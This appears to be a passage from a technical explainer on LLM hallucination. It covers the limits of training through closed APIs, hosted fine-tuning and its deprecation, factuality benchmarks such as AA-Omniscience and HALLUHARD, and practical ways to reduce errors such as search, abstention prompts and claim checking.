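A text-only API does not return the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$. Each gradient contains one number for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight affects the answer's log-probability. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore has eight billion numbers per gradient.

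At the first training step, a user who has built preference pairs from API answers knows everything in the formula except the gradients. The policy still equals the reference model, so $m$ is 0 and $\sigma(-m)$ is 1/2 for every pair. At later steps, the user also needs the probability of each answer, which they can't estimate by sampling. If an answer has 300 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability below $10^{-46}$, so the user would never see it twice.

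GRPO has the same gap. Leaving out the clipping and the KL penalty, token $t$ of answer $i$ pushes the weights in the direction

$$A_i\,w_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}|x,y_{i,<t}).$$

For GRPO, a user of a closed API can sample eight answers, score them and calculate each advantage $A_i$. The ratio $w_{i,t}$ is 1 for the first update on a fresh batch, so the user again lacks only the gradient. GRPO then samples its next batch of answers from the updated model, which the user can't do because the API keeps serving the old one.

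A user who can score answers can still get the result that training aims for, one question at a time. Under the penalised objective, the optimal distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. *Rejection sampling* draws from this distribution using only the model's text output. The user samples an answer, computes its reward $R$, and keeps it with probability $e^{(R-R_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. If the answer is rejected, the user tries again.

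If the model from the first section, which is right 10% of the time, gets a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the procedure keeps every true answer and 13.5% of the false ones. About 45% of the kept answers are then true, the same share as at the training optimum, and each kept answer takes 4.5 draws on average. A user with a reliable verifier would do better to reject every false answer, which takes ten draws on average. The API user has to repeat this search for every question, whereas training does it only once.

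### Hosted fine-tuning

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model without access to its gradients, but they can use only the models and methods that the provider offers. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as the models that can be trained on preference pairs. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a non-preferred one, and the customer can set $\beta$ from 0 to 2.

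Customers can rank the answers by factual precision before uploading them, so Tian and colleagues' method fits this format. The length-matched pairs of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also fit, as do FLAME's extra pairs for fact-seeking instructions. Mask-DPO doesn't fit, because the format can't exclude individual sentences from the loss.

After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 safety categories, such as harassment and self-harm, and blocks the model if it fails too often in any of them. None of them covers factual accuracy, so the customer has to test that separately.

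OpenAI's *reinforcement fine-tuning* came closer to GRPO with a factuality reward. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* describes a programmable grader that scores each response by the customer's criteria, such as accuracy. In principle, a customer could have set the grader to penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. But a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reports that only o4-mini supported this training, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini to shut down in October 2026.

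OpenAI is closing the rest of the service as well. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives this schedule:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo shut down |
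| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |

On this schedule, active customers in December 2026 have about a month left to train GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini with SFT or DPO. The resulting models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, listed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for both SFT and DPO in May 2026, and GPT-4o mini for SFT only. It extended training on the two GPT-4o models for current customers, according to a post on its blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). The available version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so these customers must choose between tuning an old model and using a current one untuned.

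A user who can get only text from a closed model could instead train an open model on its answers, since SFT needs only target text. Providers' terms have often restricted using outputs to train competing models, so users should check the current terms. The training may also work badly, because the closed model's answers will contain facts that the open model never learned. In the Mask-DPO experiments, preferred answers from another model helped much less than preferred answers from the model being trained.

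### What developers disclose

Developers publish some results for their main products but much less about how they achieved them. In August 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates for GPT-5 on LongFact and on FActScore's biography prompts, which outsiders can also run. OpenAI's charts show rates on biographies from 3.7% to 37.7% for seven models with browsing disabled, and from 1.0% to 5.7% for five of those models with browsing enabled.

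The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in a "capability-hallucination evaluation". Since 12.2 is about three times 4.2, the two results probably come from the same test, so the benchmark score may have little to do with facts about the world.

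A more relevant test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model's response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings.

The choice of conversations may have helped Astra. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, the test includes questions Sol had already failed, and an equally accurate model would probably score better on those. The share of responses with any error also falls when responses get shorter, even if their precision doesn't improve. Outsiders can't check either possibility because the conversations are private.

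They can't tell what caused the improvement either. In the card's section on data and training, OpenAI describes filtering the data and using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, but mentions no reward for factual accuracy. Astra's improvement may have come from factuality training, a better base model or both. Meta's researchers have published full recipes for small Llama models, but publishing a recipe doesn't show that a company uses it in its products.

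Developers also build some of the public tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the benchmark and has the top-ranked model on it.

### Choosing a model by its error rate

Users who can't train a model can still choose one that makes fewer errors. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how well models recall facts and whether they recognise gaps in their knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. For the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

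Let $c$ be the share of questions a model answers correctly and $w$ the share it answers wrongly. The two main scores are

$$\text{net score}=100\,(c-w),\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{w}{1-c}.$$

The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined to answer. A model that got 90% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the other 10% would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers were false.

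At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The formulas make it possible to fill in the figures marked "about":

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |

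Fable answered more questions correctly but also gave over four times as many wrong answers. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a correct one. A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model a good choice. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

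Developers could train on the public questions to raise their scores, so Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on public and private questions. Net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign of such training. The ranking will have changed since then, as OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

Tests with short questions are a poor guide to how well a model writes long answers with citations. To test such answers, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 950 opening questions for *HALLUHARD*, covering legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. A second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

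For the first three subjects, an automatic judge samples five claims from each response and looks up the cited sources. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim, so a true claim with the wrong citation also counts. For code, the hallucination rate is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Average | Code | Legal | Medical | Research |
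|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (reasoning) | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |

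These scores date from February 2026, and most of the models now have newer versions, but the size of the differences is still informative. With thinking off, GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% and GPT-5 averaged 71.8%, so moving to the newer model cut the rate by 13 points with no training by the user. The four open-weight configurations scored between 75.8% and 80.1%, so someone who trains an open model to reduce hallucination may start from a higher error rate than a closed model already has.

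### Getting fewer errors from the same model

Web search produced the largest gain in these tests, halving Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. But search made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal questions and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on code.

Search corrects a model's references more reliably than it makes the model's claims match them. On research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share without support in the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining unsupported claims partly to PDFs, which the models often can't open from a link. A user who already has the right documents can avoid this problem by pasting their text into the prompt.

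Retrieved documents can also make a model answer when it should abstain. In the TruthRL experiments, the untrained Llama model abstained less often when given retrieved pages, so it gave slightly more wrong answers as well as more correct ones.

Many APIs let the user set how much a model reasons before it answers. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Starting a new conversation may also help, because 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first response reappeared later in the same conversation.

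Users can easily ask a model to abstain rather than guess, and can even state the stakes in the prompt, such as one point for a correct answer and a loss of nine for a wrong one. Whether the model complies depends on its training. For example, DeepSeek-V3 guessed Adam Kalai's birthday despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

Newer models can use the option to answer "Unsure" more sensibly. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of a set of multilingual factual questions wrongly and chose "Unsure" for 55.2%. The effect of offering this option is unknown without a run that left it out.

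Asking a model to abstain probably works best when the question is about something that doesn't exist. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* page describes a "dangerous middle zone" of niche facts, which appear only rarely in the training data. Models tend to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers, but fill in plausible details about real, obscure ones.

Users can catch some guesses by asking the model the same question more than once. If a model picks birthdays at random, two answers will agree only about once in 365 tries, so a user can discard answers that differ. When Kalai and colleagues tried this rule on four frontier models, both errors and accuracy fell. The rule can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

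The cost grows with the number of samples. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a 1,000-token answer costs 5 cents and ten samples cost 50 cents.

Checking claims afterwards can catch consistent errors too, because it relies on outside evidence. API users could, for example, copy the judge that Fan and colleagues built for their benchmark. For each claim, a model writes search queries, reads full web pages and PDFs as well as search snippets, and stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times. Searches for about 120 claims from ten responses cost $0.11, not including the model calls.

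This judge agreed with the human consensus 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The two people who labelled the claims agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Each response contains about 12 claims, so people would dispute one or two of the judge's verdicts per response. A user who deletes every flagged claim will therefore lose some true statements and keep some false ones.
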